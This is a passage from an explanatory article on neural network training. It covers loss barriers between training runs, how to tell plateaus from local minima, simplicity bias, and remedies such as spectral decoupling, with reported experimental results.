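Later work has compared the end points of different training runs. Yunis describes experiments where two copies of a network share the early part of training, then train separately on the same images in different orders. If they separate late enough, there is no barrier of higher loss on the straight line between their final weights, and averaging the weights gives a network that works at least as well. Networks that share no early training usually do have a barrier between them. Some researchers have removed such barriers in very wide networks by reordering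 the hidden units, but this does not work for standard models.

The copies without a barrier between them also shared the strongest directions of their weight matrices. When Yunis added enough random noise to the weights early in training, the copies no longer shared these directions, and a barrier appeared between them. Early training therefore seems to determine which family of solutions a network reaches. This is consistent with the lasting effects of early blur, and it could be true even if all of those solutions have a low training loss.

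### Telling the cases apart

The average gradient can be small in all four situations, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. It helps to also check the error signal, which is how strongly the loss on one image depends on the network's output. On a plateau, the error signal is large on many images, but small weights or cancellation between images keep the average gradient small.

| Situation | Training error | Error signal | Curvature | Longer training | Restart without the easy feature |
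|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels already fitted | Near zero | Near zero | Almost flat | Little or no help | Network learns the harder feature |
| Plateau near a saddle point | High | Large on many images | Downward in some direction, but sometimes too flat to measure | Helps eventually | Search for the harder feature remains |
| Spurious local minimum | Higher than the network could reach | Large on some images | Not downward in any direction | No help | Outcome depends on the data |
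| Early blur | Not decisive | Not decisive | Fisher information stays high | Little help in 160 passes | A fresh start on sharp images works |

Fisher information approximates the loss's curvature but is never negative, so it cannot be used to find the directions that curve downward at a saddle point. Finding those directions requires the loss's second derivatives.

Training error can also be misleading when a network memorises exceptions, as in the experiment with 50 numbers. Randomising one feature at a time on test images shows which features the network uses, and retraining without the easy feature shows what it could have learned. For the stacked images, the training loss was below 0.01, randomising the photographs changed nothing, and a network trained on the photographs alone did well. These results suggest that training stopped because the gradient faded, not because the network reached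 a local minimum.

### Remedies that worked, and some that did not

Pezeshki and colleagues propose replacing weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. For two classes, the loss on an image becomes

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m².

With λ = 0.01, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4, so becoming more confident on easy images beyond that margin no longer reduces it. But if x3 always equals the label, x3 alone can give every image that margin, and the pair still receives no gradient. Yunis also notes that the method needs data in which no single simple feature predicts the label perfectly.

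In one test of spectral decoupling, the colour of a handwritten digit matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but in only 10 percent of test images. The method raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network trained without colour. The network still learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. The researchers used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

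They also trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images. A version of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4 to 83.2 percent but lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 percent.

Starting from a network that already used the harder features partly helped. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on banded numbers, then added the simple number and continued training. The network still relied somewhat on the bands but also began to use the simple number. When they started from weights halfway between this network and a random one, the trained network used only the simple number.

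Combining networks did not help when they all relied on the same easy feature. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, ten networks made their mistakes on the same examples, and their combined accuracy stayed at 75 percent. When the data had many equally simple features, the networks used different ones, and combining ten raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adversarial training, which adds small changes to the training images chosen to cause errors, made the CNNs more robust on the stacked images, but they still ignored the photographs.

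Yunis's method of forbidding old directions did not work well on larger image classifiers. On a related task with new data, features from ten networks trained this way gave 30.4 percent accuracy, compared with 29.8 percent for ten networks that differed only in their random starts. Yunis suspects that the later networks learned the same features again in a different arrangement. A penalty that directly discouraged networks from forming similar representations did clearly better than random starts on image classification, but it did not improve language modelling.
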